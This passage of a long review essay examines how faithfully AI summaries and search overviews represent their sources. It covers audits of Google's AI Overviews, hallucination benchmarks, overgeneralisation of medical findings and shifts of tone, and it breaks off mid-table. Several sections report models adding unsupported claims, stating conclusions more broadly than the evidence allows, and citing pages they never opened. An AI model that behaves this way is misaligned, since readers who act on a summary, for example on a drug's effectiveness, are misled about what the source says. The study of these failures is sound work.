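These tools all leave the checking to the reader. LessWrong, a discussion forum with many long technical posts, gave part of that work to the author through an experimental feature called JargonBot. A language model picked out terms that readers might not know and drafted an explanation of each. The author could edit, approve or ignore the drafts, and by default readers saw only the approved ones. Hovering over a term brought up its explanation, with a label showing whether a person or an AI had written it.

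The team member who announced JargonBot thought a small gain in convenience could change how people read. Asking a chatbot about a term takes perhaps five or ten seconds, which interrupts a difficult text, while hovering over the term takes less than one. Some colleagues were less keen because they were already happy to ask a chatbot. The team member also worried that errors would become harder to spot as models improved. Readers can easily dismiss a clumsy definition, but a fluent one that is subtly wrong could spread through a community's discussions before anyone noticed.

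Users soon found weak explanations. One gave the purpose of a mathematical object without defining it, and another mostly repeated the words of the term it was meant to explain. Some users objected in principle, because no one stakes their reputation on a model's words. One did not want AI text added to their posts without their consent. Having authors approve the explanations addresses much of this, but authors might not approve enough terms, so the team let readers switch on the unapproved ones after a warning, which removed the main safeguard for those readers.

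The team soon stopped generating explanations automatically from saved drafts, after realising that authors might not want private writing sent to an outside AI model. It is unclear how widely authors used JargonBot after that. By March 2026, LessWrong had also adopted a stricter rule for AI text in posts, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must put any text that a model has written or substantially edited into a labelled block. The announcement demonstrated such a block, and several users replied that they could barely tell it from the rest of the post. The site had made the blocks unobtrusive so that curious readers could find out where a text came from and other readers wouldn't be distracted.

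### When nobody asks the reader to check

Links, like unobtrusive labels, help only the people who use them. Students in the PageGuide study were there to judge answers, and participants in the spatial study had questions to answer about the documents. Someone glancing at a summary on a phone has no such task and may see no reason to doubt it. Students in Fu and colleagues' reading course rarely took up the follow-up questions their chatbot suggested, so readers may well ignore optional links too. A link may even make an unsupported claim more convincing to someone who never opens it.

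Checking also takes time. Students using PageGuide spent just over a minute on each answer. At that rate, a summary with six claims would take almost seven minutes to check, about as long as many adults take to read a 1,500-word article. Most summaries should be easier to check, because the study used difficult pages, but few people would check every line. Links are more practical for the one or two claims a reader plans to act on, such as a deadline or the dose of a medicine.

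For everything else, a tool is more likely to help if the reader sees the source without having to look for it. A margin note appears next to the passage it describes, and a reader who has to select that passage has usually looked at it before reading the note. An outline with the full text under each heading has a similar advantage. Readers need more initiative to reach the source in TreeReader, because it shows the summaries first and they can stop there.

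A more realistic test of these designs would give people linked summaries of pages they already wanted to read, without telling them to check anything. Researchers could plant a few errors and compare how many people noticed them with and without links. If hardly anyone opened the source, the links would mainly help people already inclined to check.

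## How often summaries say what the source does not

Links and outlines help readers check a summary, but how much checking is worthwhile depends on how often summaries are wrong. Published error rates range from about 3% to almost 60%, mainly because researchers count different things. Some count individual claims and others count whole summaries. Some also test tools that must find the right pages before summarising them.

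### How researchers measure faithfulness

To measure faithfulness, researchers usually split a summary into single claims and compare each one with the source. Xu and colleagues audited Google's AI Overviews in spring 2026. In one example, they split a short overview of that year's NFL draft, where American football teams pick new players, into 13 claims, including the dates, the start time of each round and the channels showing the event.

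People can compare a summary with its source, but this is slow work. In large studies, a language model labels each claim, as in the system for checking a summary of 60 documents, and researchers check a sample of the labels by hand.

Some mistakes come from splitting the overviews into claims. Two people checked 100 overviews for Xu and colleagues and found only 24 faulty claims among the 1,379 the model had extracted, but the model had missed another 273 facts. In the football example, the overview names ESPN first among the channels, but none of the 13 extracted claims is about it. If the sample is typical, the audit missed about a sixth of the facts in the overviews.

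The judging model can also miss errors. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* (2026), a table of benchmark results, includes a detector from Vectara, which also ranks language models by how faithfully they summarise. Every answer the detector flagged contained an unsupported claim, but it caught only 26.9% of such answers. A newer method, RT4CHART, caught 71.8%, though about 15% of its flags were false alarms.

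*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes RT4CHART, a detector that checks each claim in an answer against overlapping chunks of the source, and then against the whole source. Its designers object that detectors like Vectara's return one score for an entire answer. A person who wants to check that score doesn't know which claim or passage to start with.

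An AI answer that matches its source is still false if the source is false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post naming himself the winner of a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

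### The spring 2026 audit of AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 queries to Google and received 7,583 overviews, of which they could check 7,491. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the pages the overview cited. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims.

| What the cited pages contained | Label in the audit | Claims | Share |
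|---|---|---|---|
| Direct support | Clear | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Support in broader or less precise terms | Vague | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Conflicting information | Ambiguous | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| A contradiction | Incorrect | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Nothing about the claim | Omitted | 6,840 | 7.0% |

Most of the unsupported claims, including the one about Coachella tickets on AXS, are labeled "omitted", meaning that the source does not mention them. The audit did not measure what the overviews left out.

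If 11% of claims are unsupported, a much higher share of answers contain at least one unsupported claim. For a summary that makes ten claims with independent errors, the chance that the source supports all ten is 0.89^10, or 31%, so the chance of at least one unsupported claim is 69%.

The overviews averaged 12.9 claims each. By the same calculation, only 22% of overviews should have been free of unsupported claims, but 41.9% were. Differences in length explain part of the gap, and errors also tend to cluster. In 205 overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims, and in 64 they supported none. A reader who needs one fact from an overview is therefore much less likely to rely on an unsupported claim than someone who uses all of it.

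The 11% could be too high because the researchers could not collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the references. If those pages supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to 5.3%. That assumption is too generous, because a claim that one cited page supports and another contradicts would still count as "ambiguous". Removing only the unmentioned claims in those overviews from the count gives a rate of about 6.7%.

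Second, some pages changed before the researchers saved them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because the overviews gave live weather figures that had changed by the time the software read the page. After the team set aside live queries such as school closures, support in the other 18 categories ranged from 86% to 95%. Support was highest for health, though the sample included only 74 health overviews.

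The rate could also be too low. People rechecked 100 of the model's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. In the other two cases, the model had overstated how well the source supported the claim. One of these was among the 20 "clear" labels, a tiny sample of the 82,933 in the audit. If one in 20 of all the "clear" claims were unsupported, the overall rate would be about 15%. These checks are consistent with any rate from 7% to 15%.

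Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited pages was largely unrelated to how faithfully the overviews represented them, so better sources alone would not fix unfaithful summaries.

### Correct answers with unsupported claims

In April 2026, The New York Times published an analysis by Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models. The analysis found AI Overviews to be 91% accurate. Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), is less reassuring.

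Oumi searched Google with questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with answers. It used GPT-5 to check whether each AI overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited text supported everything in the overview. Of the 1,609 overviews in Webb's breakdown, 9% gave a wrong answer and 52% gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim. The other 39% were correct and fully supported.

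Some wrong answers came from poor sources, but others appeared even when the overview linked to a page with the right information. One overview put the opening of the Bob Marley Museum in 1987, a year late, citing a Facebook page that gave no date, an inexact travel blog and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. Another stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member.

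Oumi found support for only 67% of claims, against 89% in the audit. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Trending searches | Difficult factual questions |
| Text the judge received | Full cited pages | Only the linked passages |
| Average claims per overview | 12.9 | 3.0 |
| Claims with support | 89% | 67% |
| Overviews with support for every claim | 41.9% | At least 39% |

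The text given to the judge probably matters most. If the evidence for a claim is two paragraphs below the linked passage, the audit counts the claim as supported and Oumi doesn't. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used text outside the linked passages. Oumi's stricter test fairly measures how well the links help readers, but it probably overstates how often the model invented something.

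The two studies found similar shares of fully supported overviews, despite the gap in how often individual claims were supported. The overviews in Oumi's study were much shorter, so each had fewer claims that could lack support.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. On the first point, Webb replies that Google has its own fact-checked version with about a quarter of the questions, and that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3%. Errors in the questions therefore probably had little effect on the result.

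The second objection is stronger. SimpleQA questions are hard and have one short answer, while many people search for explanations or advice. The 91% figure is a poor guide to those searches, and it isn't clear whether the error rate for them would be higher or lower.

This also undermines the article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The estimate seems to apply the 9% error rate to all of Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year, but only 13.7% of searches in the audit produced an overview. At that rate, the total would be closer to 7 million an hour, and lower still if overviews are wrong less often for everyday searches than for difficult trivia.

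Oumi ran the test twice, before and after Google moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Star reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but that correct answers without full support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The comparison of support uses 158 questions for which Oumi obtained usable overviews both times. In Webb's figures, 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 questions, though the article presents them as shares of the correct answers. Among correct answers alone, the share without full support rose from about 42% to 60%. A change that large is unlikely to be chance, but these 158 questions may not be typical even of SimpleQA.

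Oumi's human checks also used small samples. On a sample of 25 accurate overviews, its judge raised no false alarms and missed about 3% of the unsupported claims, according to Webb. The company promotes its detector in the same post, so it has an interest in showing that AI answers need checking.

### When the model already has the text

AI Overviews can fail because Google picks the wrong pages. Vectara's public ranking of language models avoids that problem by giving each model the article to summarise, much as a browser's summary button does. Vectara instructs the model to use only the information in the text, infer nothing, keep the article's tone and write no more than a fifth of its length. Its detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, meaning that the summary contains material the article doesn't support.

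The original test used 1,000 articles. As models improved, the top scores bunched together, so in late 2025 Vectara introduced a harder set of more than 7,700 articles. Some run to 32,000 tokens, over six times the 5,000-token limit that Mozilla's engineers describe for Firefox. About half are fairly simple, such as a news feature on panic attacks. The rest are more complex, such as a reference manual on how a chip's pins control its startup.

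Failure rates rose sharply on the new articles and were higher for long and complex texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, failed 13.6% of the time, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10%. These models are all about a year old or older, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

Surprisingly, the more capable models did worse. They may draw conclusions from the text more often, which the instruction forbids. Some of those conclusions would be correct, and a reader might welcome them, but they would still lower a summary's score.

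Vectara counts failed summaries, so its rates can't be compared directly with the audit's 11% of claims. If a summary makes ten claims and errors are independent, a 10% failure rate per summary means an error rate of about 1% per claim. This suggests that AI summaries of a single text are much more faithful to their source than AI search overviews are.

The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because the detector may miss many errors. If it caught only 26.9% of faulty summaries, as in Wizwand's table, a measured rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 37%. This is only a rough estimate, because the table covers different texts and perhaps a different version of the detector.

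Vectara keeps its articles private, which makes it harder for AI companies to train on them but stops outsiders from repeating the test. Vectara sells the detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and recommends them at the end of its announcement. Browsers may give their models looser instructions than Vectara's, which could lead to more unsupported claims.

### Chatbot answers about the news

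The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC reported a much higher figure in October 2025. They examined more than 3,000 chatbot answers about news and found a significant issue in 45%. In the BBC's own comparison, the share with such issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

The chatbots were answering questions, so they could go wrong by finding an outdated article or relying on their training, which are different errors from summarising an open page badly. An answer with no false statements could also have a significant issue, such as poor sourcing or missing context. The models are also more than a year old. The study gives good reason to be careful when asking a chatbot about the news, but it provides little evidence of how accurate a button that summarises one article is.

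### Summarising from memory

A model that receives a page can mix its contents with what the model learned in training. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, tested how well models can summarize books from memory alone. (This is not the team that followed students on the AI course.) They asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for detailed plot summaries of 25 classic books. In one condition, the model received only the title and author. In the other, it received the full text and an instruction not to use anything it already knew about the book.

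For every book, each of the two models wrote five summaries from memory and five from the full text. Both models then compared each summary from memory with each one from the full text and chose the more complete. This gave 25 comparisons per book for each pairing of writer and judge. On average, summaries from the full text won in every pairing.

For some books, though, the summaries written from memory did better than those written from the full text. Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* from memory won almost every comparison, as did some of those of *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is close to half a million words long. Summaries from memory also came out ahead in most pairings for *Ulysses*. The researchers read samples for these four books and generally agreed with the judges. They found that some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete.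 They suggest that a model can lose track of material in the middle of a very long book, and that summarizing from memory avoids this problem.

The judges compared the summaries' completeness, not their faithfulness, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models add unsupported claims from memory when they have the text. But it shows that a detailed, plausible summary isn't proof that the model used the source.

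The risk is smaller for most web pages. An article published this morning can't be in a model's training data, although the model may add background from training, such as a politician's former job. The risk is greater when a page departs from a familiar account, as a revised medical guideline does, or when a paywall hides most of a well-known article. The researchers cite work showing that models tend to follow the supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Having the text usually improves accuracy too. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time, and the company told the newspaper that AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results first.

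### A test for browser summaries

To find the error rate of today's page summaries, researchers would have to test the summary buttons in Chrome, Edge, Safari and Firefox. They would need a sample of the pages people really summarise, including long reports, discussion threads and pages with tables as well as news. They should save each page when they summarise it, so that later changes don't look like errors. They should also save the text that the browser extracts, where they can get it, to tell whether an error came from the extraction (the claim matches the extracted text but not the page) or from the model (the claim matches neither).

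Two people should check every claim in a summary against the whole page, without knowing which browser produced it, and mark the errors that could change what a reader does. If a model helps with the judging, people should recheck hundreds of the claims it accepts, because errors among those are the easiest to miss. The results should include error rates per claim and per summary, broken down by page length.

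Researchers need altered pages to test whether a model summarises from memory instead of from the page. They could copy pages about famous people or events, change a few dates and names, and see whether the summaries give the original details. They should also have some pages summarised several times, because the wording can vary. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same query on different days, only 0.06% of the pairs had identical text.

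If each browser were tested on 1,000 different pages, a measured failure rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. That would be precise enough to distinguish a browser that fails on 10% of pages from one that fails on 5%.

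## What summaries leave out, overstate or tilt

A summary can mislead even when every sentence has some basis in the source, because it can leave out details that limit a claim. Suppose an article says, "Among 60 retired teachers, walking for half an hour a day may have improved sleep over six weeks." A summariser could shorten that sentence in three steps.

| What the summariser cuts | What remains |
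|---|---|
| The sample | Walking for half an hour a day may have improved sleep over six weeks. |
| The time frame | Walking for half an hour a day may improve sleep. |
| The hedge | Walking for half an hour a day improves sleep. |

Each step removes only a few words, and a link from the last version still leads to a passage about walking and better sleep. But a 30-year-old nurse who works nights has little reason to think the original result applies to her, and nothing in the last version would make her doubt that it does.

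Every summary drops material, and a 100-word summary of a 1,500-word article loses more than 90% of the words. An omission therefore matters only if the missing material would change the reader's conclusion, which depends on what the reader wants. The teachers are a minor detail to someone deciding whether to open the article, but they matter to someone deciding whether to take up walking.

In the example, omissions lead to an overgeneralisation, meaning that the summary states a conclusion more broadly than the source does. A summary can also change the framing, so that its tone or emphasis differs from the source's even though the facts are right.

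### Broader conclusions than the source

To find out how often models overgeneralise, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. These were 200 abstracts (the short summaries that open research papers) and 100 full medical articles, all from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

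- a generic, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- a result in the present tense, such as "coffee does not increase" a symptom, where the source might say only that it did not do so in the study;
- a recommendation, such as advice to use a treatment, where the source might only describe the result.

A text counted as broad if it contained at least one of these. For each model, Peters and Chin-Yee calculated how many more summaries than sources had a broad conclusion. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, so its overgeneralisation rate was 45%. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were true.

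The table gives the rates for the six newer models, which Peters and Chin-Yee tested on the medical abstracts in March 2025. They simply asked for a summary in one prompt, told the model to work step by step in another, and told it to avoid inaccuracies in a third.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
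| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

The 26–73% range that Peters and Chin-Yee highlight covers only the first three models. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Newer models were often worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 30% on the simple prompt.

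Some of the changes could affect treatment. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, tested at two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

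Telling models not to "introduce any inaccuracies" raised the odds of a broad conclusion to 1.9 times those with the simple prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that the instruction led to longer summaries, which had more chances to include a broad claim, and one such claim was enough for a summary to count.

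Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. If 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, this would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries had one, which is a little over twice as many rather than five times. The odds varied widely around this average. They were about twice the human level in one test of GPT-4 Turbo and about 29 times in the test of DeepSeek.

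### When broader wording is a mistake

In the newsletter post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts that models often broaden the wording of abstracts but disputes that this is always an error. An abstract is one of the most cautious parts of a paper, and researchers usually go further in the discussion section, where they explain what the results might mean. Grawitch argues that readers expect a summary to include some of this interpretation. If so, Peters and Chin-Yee may be counting reasonable inferences as mistakes.

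The study's own figures partly support this objection, because a change of tense is enough for a summary to count as broadening the abstract's claims. For the four older models, the number of summaries that broadened a cautious abstract equals the number that changed past tense to present, under every prompt tested. Many of those summaries also turned a limited claim into a generic one, but the published totals don't show how many changed only the tense. In one of the study's examples, the main difference is that the summary says surgery "is associated" with less cancer, where the abstract says "was associated". New recommendations, probably the riskiest change, appeared in no more than 5% of the older models' summaries.

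The dulaglutide example is harder to defend because someone who reads only the summary can't check the broad claim against the doses and the length of the trial, as a reader of the full paper can.

Grawitch also objects to the comparison with human writers. Experts write the *Journal Watch* summaries for other experts, so these may be more cautious than most human summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge this, and add that university press offices and marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate. They also note that top medical journals often prefer the past tense, so house style may explain part of the gap. Still, the human summaries showed no statistically significant increase in broad conclusions over the articles, so a summary can evidently be useful to doctors without broadening the result.

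When Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not reliably make the same generalisations. Grawitch makes clear that the test covered only two models and one article, so it is weak evidence that newer models have improved.

### How people read an unquantified claim

The effect of wording also depends on how readers interpret it. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" could refer to some statins or all of them, and to some patients or all. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 research conclusions on 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic statement like the one about statins, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely it applied,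 how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The team put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 runs each.

On a five-point scale of how widely a result applies, participants rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than the generic ones, and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower. So tense affects how people understand a result, although the average effect is modest. The effect was probably smaller than average for laypeople, because psychologists and biomedical researchers reacted more strongly than laypeople to the change from generic to past tense.

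Laypeople also rated generics as applying more widely than the specialists did, by about a third of a point above psychologists and half a point above biomedical researchers. Both models gave higher ratings than laypeople. A scientist who writes a generic may therefore expect readers to supply limits that many of them won't.

Participants found past-tense claims very slightly more credible than generics, and hedged claims a little less credible. When asked how best to report a typical positive finding, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it was clear and confident. These answers don't show how ChatGPT-5 writes summaries, but they fit the tendency Peters and Chin-Yee found in earlier models.

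### Overstatement in newer models

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested much newer models, though on longer tasks than summarising a page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines research reports that AI systems write from many sources. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if the cited documents support part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than the evidence. In one report, a system concluded that three techniques together would keep a very large model from slowing down. The sources showed that each technique could improve efficiency in some settings, but none reported a test of all three together.

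For each main conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for limits and contradictions. A model then scored the conclusion for smoothing, from 1 (none) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues count a conclusion as materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol reached that level on 23–32% of conclusions, depending on the set of questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 45–54% and Gemini Deep Research on 85–93%. These rates may be too high, because a person who scored a sample of the conclusions agreed that the problem was material in only 62% of the cases the model had flagged.

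Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from short search excerpts. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave the two models the full documents, an instruction to match their claims to the strength of the evidence, or both.

| What the model received | Misleading conclusions, GPT-5.6 Luna | Misleading conclusions, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
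| Web search and the instruction | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and the instruction | 12% | 25% |

A browser that summarises an open page already gives the model the full text, at least if the page is short. The results suggest that browser makers could reduce overstatement by adding a good instruction, and that the earlier study's accuracy prompt failed partly because it was vague. "Avoid inaccuracies" gives no guidance about samples, time frames or hedges. But the two studies' tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, and summarising one article is easier than weighing dozens of conflicting documents.

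The second study suggests that models may overstate how much is known about a question even when they can correctly judge it to be unstudied. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 open research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 98% of them as unstudied when asked, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear, so the questions sounded partly answered. When Zyskind built the answers from the model's judgement and separate checks of the cited papers, 95% made it clear.

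A summary tool could use a similar check by asking the model to compare its draft with the page before the reader sees it. Older models would have been less reliable at this. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tested how well models turn research papers into policy briefs, found that leading models at the time often accepted overstated claims as fully supported.

### Changes of tone

A summary can keep a conclusion's limits and still change how a reader feels about it. For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases.

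Three of the four models (Phi-3-mini, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B) were small enough to run on modest hardware. The fourth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already old. Phi-3-mini changed the label of 34.5% of the reviews, while the others changed about 15%.

Most changes were to or from neutral. The most common change for reviews was from positive to neutral, so these models tended to tone down praise. Complete reversals were rare. Depending on the model, only 1.4–2.2% of review summaries went from negative to positive.

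A changed label doesn't always mean a worse summary. In one of the study's examples, a reviewer calls a Samsung tablet fun and useful, lists several problems and finally returns it. The labelling model rated the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative. Many shoppers would consider the summary fair, because it mentions the customisation and the apps as well as the problems, and ends with the return.

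Later that year, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, added two newer models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, and the average rose to 26.42%. They also had 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms, though the university describes it as "32% more likely".

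The researchers picked examples in which the tone had changed dramatically, such as from negative to positive. The experiment is good evidence that a large shift in tone can affect what people say they would buy, but it doesn't measure the effect of a typical summary.

It is also unclear whether review summaries generally lean towards praise. In *Soft Deception by Design*, presented in slides for the US Federal Trade Commission, Quan and Shen conclude that AI summaries systematically make reviews sound more favourable. Holtz, responding to their work, called this too broad because they had used one summarising model and one set of TripAdvisor reviews. Their conclusion also conflicts with the Amazon results, in which summaries more often toned down praise. The direction of the tilt probably depends on the model, the instruction and whether the tool summarises one review or many.

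### Which part of the text gets the attention

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries favour the beginning of a text. They split each source into thirds and used software to score how similar in meaning the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as biased if it scored at least 0.05 higher for the beginning than for the middle. In the first version of the study, 5.94% of summaries were biased. With the two newer models included, the average was 10.12%, and Gemma 3 reached 23.7% on the Amazon reviews.

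This is only a rough measure of omission. It ignores the final third of the text, where a product review may mention that the buyer returned the item, and it treats every part as equally important. When Alessa and colleagues defended treating all parts of an interview that way, the scientist overseeing the paper's peer review replied that if the assumption were true, "there would be no point in summarization". Favouring the beginning works for summaries of news stories, but it would be a fault in a summary of a research paper whose limitations come near the end.

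Summarising texts in parts, an obvious remedy for bias towards the beginning, made the measured bias worse. The researchers had Llama 3 8B summarise the beginning, middle and end of each review separately, then joined the results. The combined summaries were more similar to the text as a whole, but the share that favoured the beginning rose from 7.0% to 15.1%.

### AI and human summaries of the news

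These studies of tone didn't include human summaries, so they can't show whether people would have done better. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2026) compared 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, produced by 27 systems, with summaries written by people. It counted summaries as framed if they favoured a particular interpretation, for example through loaded wording, blame or selective emphasis. In one case, the human summary reported that, according to a study, sellers in South Africa had passed off donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A system's summary described a "growing scandal" over meat products, which could also be accurate but steers how readers feel about the news.

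Several of the more capable systems, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, framed the news more often than people did. People framed about 53% of their summaries on politics and 31% of those on health and science. Small systems often had lower rates than people, but partly because their summaries were poor. All the systems are old, since the summaries come from two collections published in 2024, and some of the systems date back to GPT-2.

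A jury of three AI models decided which summaries were framed. Experts checked 320 of its decisions, all on AI summaries. They agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" labels and judged 16.3% of the summaries labelled "not framed" to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct every framing rate. If the jury labelled half of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate would be 0.5 × 77.8% + 0.5 × 16.3%, or about 47%. They applied the same correction to the human summaries, although the jury may make different mistakes with human writing.

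Length may also explain part of the difference. Framed texts averaged 147 words and the others 83, and a longer text has more room for interpretation. Systems trained on this collection of BBC summaries framed stories 8 to 19 percentage points less often than their untrained counterparts, so the extra framing is not inevitable when a machine writes the summary.

### A fair comparison with human summarisers

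None of these studies shows whether a current model omits more of what matters than a competent person would in the same number of words. To find out, researchers would first have to decide what matters, and should do so before anyone writes a summary. Several people could read each page with a stated purpose, such as deciding whether to try a treatment, and list the points that would change their decision. A summary would then be marked down for dropping a limitation or hedge that affects the decision, but not for a harmless change of tense.

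Professional summarisers and current models should then get the same page, purpose and word limit. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, controlled for length by using only human summaries of 95 to 105 words, but it had only one for each text. Several would be better, because two good summarisers will often choose different points. If half of the human summaries leave out a point, a model's summary is not clearly worse than theirs for leaving it out too.

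Human raters should check which of the listed points each summary includes, without knowing who wrote it, and record added material separately. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) points out that human summarisers often add background on purpose, while models are more likely to make things up, so a test that counts every addition as an error is unfair to people. AI judges could help with the counting, but they may favour their own writing or whichever summary comes first.

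Finally, new readers should each see an AI summary, a human summary or the full page, and say what they would do. If readers of the AI summaries decide differently from full-page readers more often than readers of the human summaries do, the models are leaving out, overstating or tilting something important. Some pages should have a crucial qualification near the end, because a model that always favours the beginning would do well if the test used only news stories, which usually put the main points first.

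## Whether readers notice errors, and what unnoticed errors do

A reader who has only the summary can catch few of its faults. They may notice a claim that conflicts with something they already know, or two sentences that contradict each other. But nothing in the summary shows what it left out or which hedges it dropped. Comparing it with the page would reveal more, though checking every line means reading the page, which takes up the time the summary saved.

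People miss many errors even when they are checking for them. Students in the PageGuide study had the source in front of them and only had to judge answers, yet without highlights they misjudged 40% of the wrong ones. Ordinary readers must first suspect that something is wrong, so whether they notice errors depends a lot on how much they trust the tool.

### Why users' trust is weak evidence

In the 2026 *Digital News Report*, 44% of people who use chatbots for news said they trust news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't. Overall, 20% trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. The Reuters Institute says the gap between users and non-users suggests that low trust comes largely from people who don't use the technology, and that users think it performs reasonably well.

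The gap in trust between users and non-users would probably exist even if users learned nothing from experience. People who trust chatbots are more likely to start using them, and people who catch a serious error may stop and become non-users. The survey fits this explanation, since markets with more trust in chatbot news also have more use of it. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reproduces a chart in which differences in trust account statistically for 81% of the differences in use, though the chart can't show whether trust or use came first.

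Users also learn from experience only about the errors they find. Suppose someone reads 100 chatbot answers, 20 of which contain an unsupported claim, and checks five against their sources. They will typically find one faulty answer and may conclude that the chatbot is right 99% of the time.

Among chatbot users who click through to news sources, 44% say they want to verify the news and 43% say they want to know more about the source, according to The Decoder. Both motives are less common among people who click through from search engines or social media. These figures leave out users who don't click through, so they don't show how many errors users catch overall.

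### Judging a text by its style

Readers who don't have the source often judge a text by how it sounds. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with a background in machine learning rated abstracts of papers in that field. Each abstract had three versions: the original, one that a language model wrote from the full paper, and the original edited by the model. The papers predated ChatGPT, so humans almost certainly wrote the originals.

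The researchers told about half of the participants who had written each abstract. The other 33 had to guess.

| Actual writer | Guessed AI | Guessed a person | Guessed a person with AI editing |
|---|---|---|---|
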